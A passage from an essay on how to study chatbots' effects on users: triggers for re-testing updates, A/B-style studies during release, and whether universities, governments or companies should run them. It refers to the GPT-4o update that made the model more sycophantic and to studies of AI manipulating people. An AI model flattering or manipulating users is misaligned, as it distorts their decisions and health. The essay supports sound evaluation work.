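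There is therefore a strong case for testing a new medical product first, but a weak one for doing so with every minor update to a general chatbot. For changes between these extremes, developers need a rule for when a new study is required. Google DeepMind repeats its risk assessment when a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. That rule suits risks from weapons and cyberattacks, but the GPT-4o update might not have triggered it, because the update made the model more sycophantic rather than more capable. For interaction harms, a jump in a sycophancy score would be a more useful trigger.

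A company could also avoid much of the delay by running the study during the release. It would give the new version to a small random share of users, keep a comparison group on the old one, and survey both groups about their decisions before releasing it more widely. OpenAI's A/B test already had most of this structure. For medical advice, users would have to agree to take part, and the company would need a way to find out whether they got the right care.

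### Who can run the studies?

University researchers can test any chatbot that offers an API, as the Oxford team did. They usually can't test a model before its release, and the API version may behave differently from the app. They can also study public archives of conversations such as WildChat. But the people who share their chats may not be typical, and researchers can't normally contact them afterwards to ask what they did.

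Governments can pay for larger experiments. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute presents results from nearly 100,000 people who interacted with AI systems. A public body doesn't profit from a favourable result, and it is better placed than a university to ask for early access to a model. But even large experiments can't show how often people encounter the same behaviour in daily use, so researchers need company records to measure that.

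Companies could run the best studies because they have the unreleased models, the users and the logs, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. An ethics committee inside Google DeepMind, chaired by outside academics, approved Google's human study of manipulation. This protects participants but doesn't give outsiders control over which topics the company tests, what it compares the model with or what it publishes. Independent testers examined Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation by sending it prompts, and the report describes no outside study of the model's effect on people.

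Handing over the logs would also threaten users' privacy, because they contain some of the most private things people write. As a compromise, outside researchers can specify an analysis for the company to run on its own computers, and the company releases only the totals. Users can also donate their own chat histories, as the 19 people in the delusion study and the 408 Prolific workers did, but donors are self-selected and there are rarely enough of them to estimate how common a harm is.

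OpenAI's published account of the GPT-4o update doesn't include an estimate of how it affected users' decisions, relationships or health. Some users got the update in an A/B test before everyone else, so it may still be possible to compare what the two groups did in those weeks. Outside researchers would need OpenAI's help to do this, because only OpenAI knows who was in each group.
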